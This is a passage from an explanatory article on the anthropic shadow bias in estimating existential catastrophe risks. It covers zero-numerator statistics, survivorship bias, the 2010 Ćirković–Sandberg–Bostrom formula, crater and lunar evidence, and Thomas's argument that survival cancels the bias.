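# Anthropic shadow and the estimation of catastrophe risks that have no precedent

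## What a record of survival can and cannot show

Anthropic shadow is a proposed bias in estimates of how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe that would wipe it out. People usually estimate how often something happens by counting how often it has happened before, which works well enough for floods or house fires. But an event that killed every observer and kept new ones from arising would never appear in any observer's history, so according to the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow*, risk estimates based on past frequencies are too low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed a formula for the effect in 2010, and critics have since argued that there is no such bias.

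Humanity's record contains no human extinction, but the same would be true of any species still around to keep a record, whether its risk of extinction had been high or low. The dispute is about what, if anything, such a record shows about that risk.

A hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time or per trial, that a given kind of catastrophe happens. Dams, surgical procedures and asteroid impacts all have hazard rates. The difficult cases are terminal catastrophes, which end all observers in a place and let none arise there afterwards. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was not terminal in this sense, because mammals survived the impact and humans later evolved from them.

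### Learning from nothing happening

Geologists cannot decide whether the volcano above a hypothetical town has a hazard rate of 1% or 10% per century. They have no reason to favour either hypothesis, so they give each a prior probability of 50%. A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence is considered. Someone then searches the town archive and finds no record of an eruption in the past ten centuries.

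How probable a hypothesis makes the evidence is its likelihood. At 10% per century, the chance of getting through one century is 0.9, and the chance of getting through ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At 1% per century it is 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90. Following Bayes' theorem, the geologists multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For the more dangerous hypothesis this gives:

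0.5 × 0.35 / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.28

The 28% is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. The thousand quiet years are some evidence of safety, but they lower the geologists' overall estimate of an eruption in the next century only from 5.5% to 3.5%.

When an event has never happened, its hazard rate could usually be anything, not just one of two candidate values. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, and it is common in medicine. Quigley, Revie and Dawson's *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that runs short of heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The observed frequency is 0/100, but this doesn't show that the risk is zero.

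Pierre-Simon Laplace found one way to get a better number. Write h for the unknown hazard rate and n for the number of trials without an event, and start from a uniform prior, on which every value of h between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The likelihood of n clean trials is (1 − h)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives a posterior density of (n + 1)(1 − h)ⁿ, which piles up near zero as n grows. The chance of an event on the next trial is the average value of h under that posterior:

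(n + 1) × ∫ h(1 − h)ⁿ dh = (n + 1) × 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For the hospital it gives a probability of 1/102, a little under 1%. The rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk, not a best guess. The bound is the largest risk h that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record after n observations, so it solves (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − h) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − h) is close to −h when h is small, h ≈ 3/n. With 100 patients the bound is 3% (more precisely, 2.95%). If the true risk were 3%, about one hospital in twenty would still get through 100 patients without an incident. Statisticians call 3/n an upper bound at 95% confidence, and Quigley and colleagues advise using it only with 30 or more observations.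 For a best guess they prefer 2/(5n), which is 0.4% here, less than half of Laplace's figure.

The same arithmetic applies to centuries as to patients, so even a long record of survival is compatible with considerable risk. A hundred centuries without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of 3% per century, and at that rate a civilization would more likely than not end within 23 centuries.

Choosing the prior is harder than doing the arithmetic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, and the rule of succession gives an estimate of 1/169, or 0.59%. But the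 rule of succession assumes a uniform prior, which puts half its weight on risks above 50%, and that is absurd for a drug of this kind. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gives an estimate of 0.022%, about 27 times lower. The choice of prior often hardly matters when many events have been recorded, but it can determine the estimate when there have been none, and even the priors that statisticians regard as neutral give different estimates.

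Choosing the highest estimate to be safe doesn't help either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive, after some 13,000 negatives, in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. The doctors had to estimate the test's false-alarm rate, although it had never given a false alarm. The rule of three gives a high rate, which looks cautious but makes the positive result easier to dismiss, because it puts the chance that the baby is ill at 1.8%. The average estimate that Winkler and colleagues recommend puts that chance at 5.3%.

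Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event from the count of past outcomes alone. Applied to 5,000 years of sunrises, it gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace added that the odds are far better for anyone who knows what makes the sun rise.

### When the failures are missing

All of these methods assume that a bad outcome would have been recorded. If the hospital had shredded the file of every patient who died, 100 files with no deaths would be worthless as evidence unless somebody remembered how many patients there had been.

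Investment fund data have this problem, known as survivorship bias, because funds that do badly tend to close or merge into other funds, and many databases list only the ones still running. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) gathered data on every diversified US equity fund they could find between 1962 and 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end, and these had performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. Looking only at the survivors would overstate average performance by 0.07% a year in a one-year sample and by about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. Carhart and colleagues say the bias grows with the length of the sample because funds usually close after several bad years in a row. In their model, if a single bad year were enough to close a fund, the bias would be the same for samples of any length.

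Poorly performing funds still disappear more often than successful ones. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 23% of the worst-performing quarter of US equity funds merged or shut down within the next five years, against 10% of the best quarter. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti 2026) explains the company's simple correction, which is to start from the list of funds that existed at the beginning of the period and count any that later vanished as having failed to beat the market. This matters a lot over long periods. Among funds that buy shares in large US companies, most of those that fell short of the index over one year still existed at the end of it, but most of those that fell short over 20 years did not.

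So survivorship bias can be corrected when someone has the original list. Carhart and colleagues had no returns for 53 of the dead funds, but they knew those funds had existed.

No such list exists for terminal catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the problem with a fishing net. A net that lets through anything shorter than 20 cm will catch only fish of 20 cm or more, so it would be wrong to conclude from the catch that the lake has no smaller ones. Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, holds that the need for an observer is in principle the same kind of filter. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, calls the resulting distortion an observation selection effect. In practice there is a big difference. A fisherman can buy a finer net, and a fund analyst would still be there whichever funds had closed, but nobody would be left to record a terminal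 catastrophe.

Asking more observers would not help either. Bostrom imagines a telepath who asks every intelligent species in the universe whether intelligent life evolved on their planet. They all answer yes, but the telepath learns nothing about how easily intelligence evolves, because the planets where it failed to evolve have nobody to answer. Likewise, every species asked about terminal catastrophes would report that it had never had one.

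Bostrom's argument applies only when we would expect observers to exist somewhere under both hypotheses. If a hypothesis makes intelligent life so improbable that we would expect none anywhere, the existence of even one observer is strong evidence against it.

Suppose the volcano's eruption were instead a terminal catastrophe, with the same two possible hazard rates, and a species looked back over ten centuries without one. The planet's chances of getting through those centuries are 0.35 under the dangerous hypothesis and 0.90 under the safer one. If the species uses these as its likelihoods, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 28%, as the geologists did. If it reasons that any species able to look back would find a clean record whatever the hazard, both likelihoods are 1 and the probability stays at 50%. The dispute over anthropic shadow centers on which calculation is right.

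### From Carter to Bostrom

The idea that observers should allow for their own existence when they weigh evidence came from cosmology. In 1974 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that what people can expect to observe is limited by the conditions observers need to exist, and called this the anthropic principle. He later regretted the name, since the point is not specific to humans, and suggested that "observer self-selection principle" might have been better. The weak version of the principle is that an observer's place and time in the universe have to be compatible with the observer's existence, and the strong version is that the universe as a whole "must" allow observers to arise at some stage.

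That "must" caused years of confusion. Some readers thought Carter was stating a triviality, and others thought he was making a claim about cosmic purpose. Bostrom (2013), in *Problems and paradoxes in anthropic reasoning*, partly blames Carter for not explaining the principles clearly. In 1986, John Barrow and Frank Tipler published an influential book that tied the weak principle to carbon-based life and added a "final" principle, according to which intelligence must appear in the universe and will then never die out. By 2000, Bostrom had counted more than thirty anthropic principles in print.

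The philosopher John Leslie cleared up much of the confusion about the anthropic principle. Leslie's version, that intelligent beings can find themselves only where intelligent life is possible, is openly a tautology, but tautologies can help to explain things. In Leslie's example, three groups of four lions have entered a wood and only eleven lions have left. It is a tautology that three fours make twelve, but it is also a good reason to stay out of the wood, because one lion is still there. Leslie also took up the Doomsday argument, which uses similar reasoning to conclude that people greatly underrate the risk of humanity dying out fairly soon.

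Bostrom thought that even the tidied-up principle was too weak to help cosmologists explain why the constants of physics seem to suit life so well. One proposal was that there are a great many universes with different constants, and that observers exist only in the suitable ones. This has to be weakened to *nearly all* observers, because in a large enough collection of universes, the random motion of particles will occasionally assemble an observer in a place otherwise unsuitable for life. The weaker claim helps explain the constants we observe only if an observer should expect to be one of the majority. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had come close to saying so in 1993, with a principle that each person's location is "picked at random" from those of all intelligent observers. Bostrom objected that this wording suggests a physical lottery, and proposed the self-sampling assumption instead.

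Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the actual observers in your reference class. If a hypothesis implies that 90% of those observers live under a yellow sun, then the probability that you live under one, given that hypothesis, is also 90%.

The reference class is the group of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn. It could be all humans or all intelligent beings anywhere, and the choice can change the answer. However, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question.

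Such reasoning uses self-locating evidence, which is information about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. Brewer and colleagues give the example of Alice, a lifelong prisoner who knows that Wales and the United States exist but does not know their populations. If she starts by treating every split of the combined population as equally likely, then on their method the fact that she is Welsh by birth raises her probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4.

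Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. If two hypotheses start out equally probable and one implies twice as many such observers, SIA makes that one twice as probable as the other.

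## The formula for underestimated catastrophe risk

The formula behind anthropic shadow comes from a debate about life on other planets. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that complex life is very uncommon, had argued that Earth was lucky to have few enough catastrophes for life to survive, but enough to clear the way for new kinds of animals. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, answered that Earth's past cannot show how unusual Earth is, because observers can only look back on a past that allowed for observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, used the same formula to warn people who estimate risks.

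### One catastrophe

The model covers one period in the past and one catastrophe that may have happened in it. P is the chance that the catastrophe happens in that period, and Q is the chance that observers survive it or still arise afterwards. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, observers are certain to exist in the model.

The paper's example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago and, on one speculative account, left only about 1,000 people alive. The example uses two illustrative numbers: a 50% chance of such an eruption in a million years of human evolution (P = 0.5) and a 10% chance that humans survive it (Q = 0.1).

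If these numbers apply to 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption, and all 500 still have observers at the end of the period. The other 500 have an eruption, and observers remain on 50 of them. So 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. But the chance of an eruption was one in two. Dividing 1/2 by 1/11 gives an overconfidence factor, η, of 5.5.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any P and Q:

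P(catastrophe happened | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the catastrophe happens and observers come through it. The bottom is the chance that observers exist at all, either because there was no catastrophe (1 − P) or because they came through one (PQ). The overconfidence factor is the true chance P divided by this fraction:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

We can rewrite this as η = (1 − P) × 1/Q + P × 1, which is a weighted average of 1/Q and 1, so η always lies between 1 and 1/Q. It gets closer to 1/Q as the catastrophe becomes less likely.

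| | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.01 | Ceiling (1/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Q = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Q = 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 9.91 | 10 |
| Q = 0.01 | 50.5 | 90.1 | 99.01 | 100 |

The effect is tiny for catastrophes that observers would probably survive, but as Q approaches 0, η grows without limit for any P below 1. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that we can have no confidence in past frequencies when the event would certainly have wiped humanity out, and they use this to criticise a well-known safety argument for particle colliders.

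A large η doesn't imply a large risk, because η is only a ratio. If P is one in a million and Q is one in a thousand, η is almost 1,000, but the true chance of the catastrophe is still one in a million.

The result also depends on the assumption that quiet planets always have observers. Ćirković points out that the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs had to be about the right size for humans to be here now, since a smaller one might have left the dinosaurs in place and a much larger one might have left nothing alive. Let R be the chance that observers exist if there is no catastrophe. The overconfidence factor then becomes ((1 − P)R + PQ) / Q, which falls below 1 whenever R is smaller than Q, that is, whenever a catastrophe makes observers more likely. In that case, the average planet with observers has had more catastrophes than the average planet. Ćirković similarly writes in a footnote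 that observers will always find enough upheaval in their past to have produced them, even if such upheaval is rare elsewhere.

### Many possible disasters

A planet's history offers more than one opportunity for disaster, so the 2010 paper extends the model to N of them. At each one a disaster happens with probability α, and a disaster is lethal with probability β, which plays the part of 1 − Q. The chance that observers exist and find exactly k disasters in their past is:

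C(N, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N opportunities produced a disaster. The next two terms are the chance that disasters happened on those occasions and on no others, and the last is the chance that none of the k was lethal. Summing the product over every k gives the overall chance that observers exist, which simplifies to (1 − αβ)ᴺ.

With the numbers from the Toba example and four opportunities, α is 0.5, β is 0.9 and N is 4. Only about 9% of planets still have observers at the end. In the model, the average planet has two disasters, but the average planet with observers has had only 0.36. The ratio is again 5.5, so adding opportunities doesn't change the overconfidence factor, but it does reduce the share of planets that still have observers.

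### Where the shadow should fall

Whether humans could exist after a catastrophe depends on its date as well as its size. An asteroid 10 km wide that struck 66 million years ago left time for humans to evolve. If the same asteroid had struck one million years ago, there would probably be nobody here today, because recovery from a mass extinction takes tens of millions of years.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom plot this on a chart of severity against time. A line slopes down towards the present, separating the catastrophes compatible with our existence from those that are not. They call this line the "anthropic compatibility boundary" and the region above it the anthropic shadow. The line need not be straight, and nobody knows exactly where it runs. Erosion and other ordinary processes also destroy evidence, but Ćirković and his colleagues think a researcher who had corrected for all of them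 would still have to correct for the shadow.

According to the 2010 paper, the bias affects a hazard if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if its frequency is uncertain enough, and if estimates of that frequency rest largely on records from Earth. It lists asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares. Estimates for these hazards depend on Earth's records to different degrees. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies. They can also use what they know of the Sun's neighbourhood to estimate the risk that a black hole will hit Earth, for which even a complete history of Earth would be no help. This external evidence would be available whether or not the hazard had struck us. The frequency of supervolcanic eruptions is harder to estimate without bias, because most of the evidence comes from Earth.

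### The missing craters

"Anthropic Shadow" offers one possible illustration, a plot of the size of every crater in the Earth Impact Database against its age. The corner of the chart for large, recent craters is empty. The only clear outlier is Chicxulub, the 66-million-year-old crater in Mexico left by the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

A simpler explanation is that large impacts are rare and the recent past is short. Suppose an impact of some dangerous size happens once every 100 million years on average. The expected number in the last million years is 0.01, so there is a 99% chance of finding none even if such impacts are harmless to observers. If no observers could survive one, the chance of finding none is 100%. An empty corner is therefore almost equally likely with or without a shadow, so it is hardly evidence for either.

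This test would be circular if the rate of one per 100 million years came from Earth's craters, because the test is meant to check that record. Astronomers can instead estimate a rate from the asteroids themselves. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, started with 42,721 known asteroids more than 5 km wide in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. They made three copies of each, to allow for different ways sunlight can slowly shift an asteroid's orbit, and simulated a billion years of motion. Forty-nine copies hit Earth, or about 16 for each set of asteroids. The number roughly doubled when they assumed the drift that better matched the asteroids now near Earth. They expect 16 to 32 impacts per billion years by asteroids wider than 5 km, but only 2 to 4 by asteroids wider than 10 km, the size usually given for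 the Chicxulub asteroid.

At those rates, the expected number of impacts by the larger kind in the last million years is 0.002 to 0.004. Even if the shadow reached back ten million years and covered everything over 5 km, the expected number would be 0.16 to 0.32, and the chance of finding none would be 73% to 85%. The 100 km wide impactor that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom use as an example would be far rarer still. These impacts are too rare for the shadow to show up in the crater record, because it could show up only if impacts were common enough for several to be missing.

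The pattern is also fragile. In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant replotted the crater data. After several corrections, including one to a crater that had appeared older than the Earth, the supposedly empty corner contained an impact. The plot of the period since Chicxulub still sloped slightly downward, but mostly because of the three biggest craters.

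The same participant's early plots had seemed to show the slope more clearly, until someone else noticed that a logarithmic time axis produces such a slope by itself. On such an axis, the period from 1 to 10 million years ago takes up as much room as the period from 100 million to 1 billion years ago. If craters of a certain size form at random, once every 2 million years on average, the first period will contain four or five and the second about 450, so the recent, right-hand side of the chart looks empty. The empty region extends further back for bigger, rarer craters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have avoided this problem by using a linear time axis.

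### Evidence from the Moon

The Moon offers a better test. It is exposed to the same asteroids as Earth and keeps its craters for billions of years, and large impacts there don't kill anyone on Earth. If humans exist only because Earth has had unusually few large impacts recently, the Moon's recent record should show more of them than Earth's, after allowing for Earth's greater size and gravity.

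In 2010, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom thought this comparison would be valuable but not feasible. Nobody could accurately date a large set of lunar craters at the time, and most of the big ones date from an exceptional bombardment about 4 billion years ago.

In *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic* (2019), Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues found a way to date younger lunar craters. A large impact throws out boulders, which stay warm during the lunar night while the soil around them cools, so a satellite can measure how rocky the ground around a crater is. The boulders slowly crumble, so rockier ground indicates a younger crater. Using nine craters of known age to calibrate the rate of crumbling, they dated 111 lunar craters at least 10 km wide, most of them less than a billion years old, and compared them with 38 craters on Earth at least 20 km wide. The two sets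 had similar ages and a similar mix of sizes.

Mazrouei and colleagues estimate that craters at least 20 km wide have formed on Earth over the last 85 million years at a rate of 3.0 ± 1.2 per million billion square kilometres per year. The rate from the Moon's record, scaled to Earth, is 2.5 ± 0.8. Earth's record therefore shows no deficit relative to the Moon's, though the comparison rests on only 13 craters on Earth and 5 on the Moon.

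The two figures are not fully independent, because the researchers used the Moon to estimate how much of Earth's surface preserves craters. Most of that surface is under water, eroded or poorly searched, and they put the usable share at about 10% by comparing Earth's crater total with the Moon's over 650 million years. This forces the two rates to match over the whole period but not over the last 85 million years, when the shadow predicts a shortfall on Earth. A separate estimate, from the areas around known craters, put the usable share at 9.6% to 13.3%.

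A more serious limitation is that most of the craters in the comparison were made by asteroids far smaller than the one that made Chicxulub, and no anthropic shadow would be expected from impacts that small. By the scaling formula in *Number of Near-Earth Objects and Formation of Lunar Craters* (Ipatov, Feoktistova and Svettsov, 2020), an asteroid 1 km wide leaves a crater about 15 km wide on the Moon.

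For larger impacts, the Moon at least gives an upper bound on the rate. Ipatov and colleagues list no lunar crater younger than 1.1 billion years that is 100 km wide or more. By their formula, a crater that size takes an asteroid of roughly 8 km. By the rule of three, the expected number of such impacts on the Moon in that time could be up to three. Earth takes about 21 hits for every one on the Moon, so the bound for Earth is about 63, or one every 17 million years. Even at that rate, the chance of an impact in the last million years would be only about 6%, so the empty corner of the crater chart is to be expected at any rate consistent with the Moon's record.

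The lunar dates also suggest that impacts have become more frequent. Mazrouei and colleagues estimate that the rate on the Earth and Moon rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago. Critics have questioned whether nine craters are enough to calibrate the method, and Ipatov and colleagues think that the list misses many craters and that a constant rate is still possible. But Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2026), in *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets*, date large craters differently, by counting the small ones on top of them, and find a rise by a factor of two to three at about 300 million years. If the rise is real, an average over a billion years understates the present danger because conditions changed, not because of an anthropic shadow.

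### Counting asteroids directly

Telescope surveys make the crater record less important. By October 2019, according to Ipatov and colleagues, surveys had found 900 of an estimated 920 near-Earth objects more than 1 km wide. Nesvorný and colleagues count 17 near-Earth asteroids wider than 5 km, only two of which are about 10 km or wider. These asteroids have not hit Earth, so the anthropic shadow does not bias this sample.

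Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge in a footnote that such searches now matter more than craters for estimating the danger. They leave open a small possibility that a population of large, dark objects has escaped notice. Nesvorný and colleagues attribute about half of all large impacts to dark asteroids, but their data come from an infrared telescope, which detects heat and so finds dark asteroids almost as well as bright ones. The possibility is harder to dismiss for comets, which their model leaves out.

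Asteroid impacts therefore no longer fit the third of the authors' own conditions very well. Supervolcanoes still do.

### From the formula to the warning

The algebra is sound. η compares the chance that a catastrophe happens in a period with the chance that it happened, given that observers exist at the end. For anyone who knows P and Q, both probabilities are correct, but they measure different things. On the 1,000 planets, 1/2 is the chance of an eruption in the next million years, and 1/11 is the chance that a planet with observers had one in the last million.

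The warning follows only if people use the second number as their estimate of the first. Ćirković derives the inequality P(catastrophe happened | we exist) ≤ P and immediately restates it as "we tend to underestimate the true catastrophic risk". The 2010 paper likewise says that in the Toba example the actual probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". That would be true of someone who estimated P from the frequency of eruptions in the histories of many inhabited planets, all with the same P. But humans have the history of one planet and don't know P. They have to weigh the possible values of P, including low ones, which would make a quiet past unsurprising.

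The 2010 paper includes a calculation of this kind in its treatment of N disasters. Instead of assuming fixed values for α and β, it gives both a uniform prior, as Laplace did, and then multiplies by the chance that observers exist and find k disasters. In the resulting expression, α and β appear in separate terms, so the danger of dying in a disaster does not affect the estimate of how often disasters happen. The estimate of α is (k + 1)/(N + 2). For a record with no disasters it is 1/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession with no correction for the shadow.

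This result depends on counting survival as evidence, and a species that took its own existence for granted would estimate a higher risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the historical record has no such bias.

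## Whether survival is itself evidence of safety

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, starts from the principle that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence. Nobody could have found a terminal catastrophe in Earth's past, but knowing that there wasn't one is still a reason to think such catastrophes are rare.

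Thomas argues that the recorded rate of disasters that could have ended life but didn't is a fair guide to their true rate, because two effects cancel out. Long survival is evidence that such disasters are rare, but for anyone who takes survival as given, the recorded number suggests that the true rate is higher than the recorded one. On this account, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom included only the second effect.

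### Jack's volcano

Thomas calls the main test case Supervolcano. In it, Earth has one inhabitant per generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack, the latest in a long line of inhabitants, knows Q but not P. He works out from the rocks how often eruptions have happened so far, none of them fatal, since he is alive. Should he believe that P is close to the frequency he has found?

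Thomas says Jack should, provided the line of generations is long enough and Jack didn't rule out any value of P at the start. Jack is in the same position as someone who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads.

This sounds least plausible when Q is 0, so that no one would have survived an eruption. Jack then knows there have been no eruptions without checking the geological record, and the 2010 paper argues that we should put no confidence in such a record. Thomas thinks Jack should still be confident that P is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, since P can't be lower and may well be a little higher, but the same is true of an estimate of zero for the chance of heads on a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The rule of succession gives a 1/1,002 chance of heads on the next flip, and the same chance of an eruption in the next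 generation after 1,000 generations without one.

### Two fishing nets

Bostrom's fishing net was supposed to show why a clean record is worthless. Thomas keeps the net but changes how it was made.

In the first version, Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about whether the pond has smaller ones. In the second version, Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. She still could not have caught a small fish, and her catch is the same as before. But now she has strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, because otherwise the designer would have made the holes smaller.

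So a catch can be good evidence even when no other catch was possible. Sarah knows the size of the holes in her net and what she caught. In both versions, once she knows the size of the holes, she learns nothing more about small fish from the catch. The versions differ in whether the size of the holes depends on what lives in the pond.

Jack also knows that Earth has reached its nth generation and that it has had no fatal eruption. Planets with frequent, deadly eruptions seldom reach an nth generation, so the fact that Earth has done so is already evidence about P. Once Jack has taken that into account, the absence of a fatal eruption adds no further evidence.

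Thomas makes the same point with people. David seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He would have found that even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten followers of the diet at random when they were young, and all ten had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The two groups could have identical medical histories and differ only in how David chose them. The dispute over anthropic shadow is largely about which group humanity resembles.

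### From a coin to a volcano

To show that Jack should reason like a coin-flipper, Thomas gets from the coin to the volcano by changing one thing at a time.

Jacob flips a coin n times to find out how biased it is. If the chance of heads is p, the probability of getting k heads is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is highest when p equals k/n, the frequency he observed, and the peak gets narrower as n grows. A result of 40% heads is only 1.5 times as likely with p = 0.4 as with a fair coin if he flips 20 times, but about 3,100 times as likely if he flips 400 times.

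Suppose a dog, Gemma, barks only at heads, each time with a known probability of 1 − q. She stays quiet throughout, which corresponds to the absence of fatal eruptions. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, her silence would be evidence that heads are rare. But he has counted k heads, and given that count, the probability of silence is qᵏ whatever the coin's bias. Her silence therefore gives him no further evidence about the bias, and his estimate stays the same.

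Jill, Jack's contemporary, lives on Mars, where nothing threatens anyone with extinction, and studies Earth's eruptions from there. If one had caused extinction on Earth, she would have been alive to find out. Her evidence has the same structure as Jacob's, with eruptions in place of heads and extinction in place of barking. The only difference is that eruptions affect how many people ever live, which coin flips normally don't.

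Jack differs from Jill because a fatal eruption would have prevented his existence. But suppose they pool what they know, so that both know how eruptions work, the value of Q, the whole history of both planets, and that Jack and Jill exist. The only remaining difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. This could matter only if being Jack were more probable at some values of P than at others. Given their shared evidence, each could only be Jack or Jill, and Thomas argues that these two possibilities are equally likely whatever the value of P. Jack should therefore agree with Jill, who should agree with Jacob.

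Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, could not be sure in advance that Earth had suffered no fatal eruption. Jack is certain because he knows that he lives on Earth and that a fatal eruption would have ended life there. He had to learn both facts, and he could not have ruled out by reflection alone that he was born on Mars.

### Twenty-two periods

A numerical example shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose a planet has had two eruptions in 22 periods, a recorded frequency of 1/11, and that Q is 0.1, as in the Toba example. One hypothesis is that the true rate equals the recorded frequency, so P = 1/11. The other is that it is 5.5 times higher, as the overconfidence factor would imply, so P = 1/2.

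A planet survives a period unless an eruption happens and is fatal, so its chance of surviving is 1 − 0.9P. This is 0.55 if P is 1/2 and 0.918 if P is 1/11. The chance of surviving all 22 periods is then about 1 in 515,000 if P is 1/2 and 15.3% if P is 1/11. Survival alone therefore favours P = 1/11 over P = 1/2 by about 79,000 to 1.

Once we take survival as given, we can compare values of P by the number of eruptions. By the 2010 paper's formula, the chance that any particular period on a surviving planet had an eruption is 1/11 if P is 1/2 and 1/101 if P is 1/11. Two eruptions in 22 periods is therefore the expected number if P is 1/2, and more than we would expect if P is 1/11. The probability of exactly two is 28.4% in the first case and 1.9% in the second, so the count favours P = 1/2 by about 15 to 1. The effect that the 2010 paper describes is therefore real.

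Multiplying the probabilities for survival and for the count gives the overall result.

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planet survives 22 periods | 1 in 515,000 | 15.3% | 1/11 by 79,000 to 1 |
| It has had two eruptions, given that it survived | 28.4% | 1.9% | 1/2 by 15 to 1 |
| Both | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 352 | 1/11 by 5,150 to 1 |
| A coin lands heads twice in 22 flips | 1 in 18,000 | 28.4% | 1/11 by 5,150 to 1 |

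The last two rows have the same ratio because they differ only by the chance of surviving two eruptions, which is 0.1 × 0.1 under both hypotheses and so cancels.

Jack ends up with the same odds whichever fact he learns first. If he counts the eruptions first, his odds move to 5,150 to 1, and learning that neither was fatal doesn't change them. If he first learns that the planet survived, his odds move to 79,000 to 1, then drop to 5,150 to 1 when he counts the eruptions.

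A longer record doesn't strengthen the case for an anthropic shadow either. With 20 eruptions in 220 periods, the count would favour P = 1/2 by about 700 billion to 1, but survival would favour P = 1/11 by about 10⁴⁹ to 1.

### Leaving out the base rate

Suppose Jack starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally probable. If he uses only the count, he ends up 94% sure that P is 1/2, but if he uses all of his evidence, he gives that hypothesis a probability of about 0.02%.

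Thomas calls the first calculation a form of base-rate neglect, a familiar mistake with medical tests. Suppose a test misses only 1% of people who have a disease and never gives a false alarm. Doctors use it on 10,000 patients with severe symptoms, of whom 9,900 are ill. The test will be negative for 99 of the ill patients and all 100 of the healthy ones, so a patient with a negative result still has about a 50% chance of being ill. Someone who ignored how strongly the symptoms indicate illness would think the negative result had ruled the disease out. In Jack's case, the eruption count corresponds to the test result and survival corresponds to the symptoms.

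Leaving something out of the likelihood isn't always a mistake. Brewer and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement over what the early appearance of life on Earth implies about how easily life begins. One earlier analysis included only the date when life began in its likelihood, another added the present age of the Earth, and theirs also includes the fact that any observers exist. They conclude that all three are correct, because whatever each one leaves out of the likelihood has to go into the prior.

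Jack can likewise take survival as given and use only the 15 to 1 from the count, as long as his starting odds already include the 79,000 to 1 from survival. He makes an error if he leaves out the survival evidence entirely.

### A biased estimator and a biased posterior

Both camps' arithmetic can be correct because they average over different things. We can imagine following a million planets with P = 1/2 and another million with P = 1/11 for 22 periods.

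On average, only about two of the dangerous planets still have observers at the end. These have had an average of two eruptions, although a planet with P = 1/2 would normally have eleven. About 153,000 of the safer planets still have observers, and these have had an average of 0.22 eruptions instead of the usual two. In both groups, survivors who estimate P from the frequency of eruptions in their own records will on average get a figure that is much too low. This makes the frequency a biased estimator. An estimator is a rule for turning data into a number, and it is biased if, for a fixed true value, its average over the possible data differs from that value.

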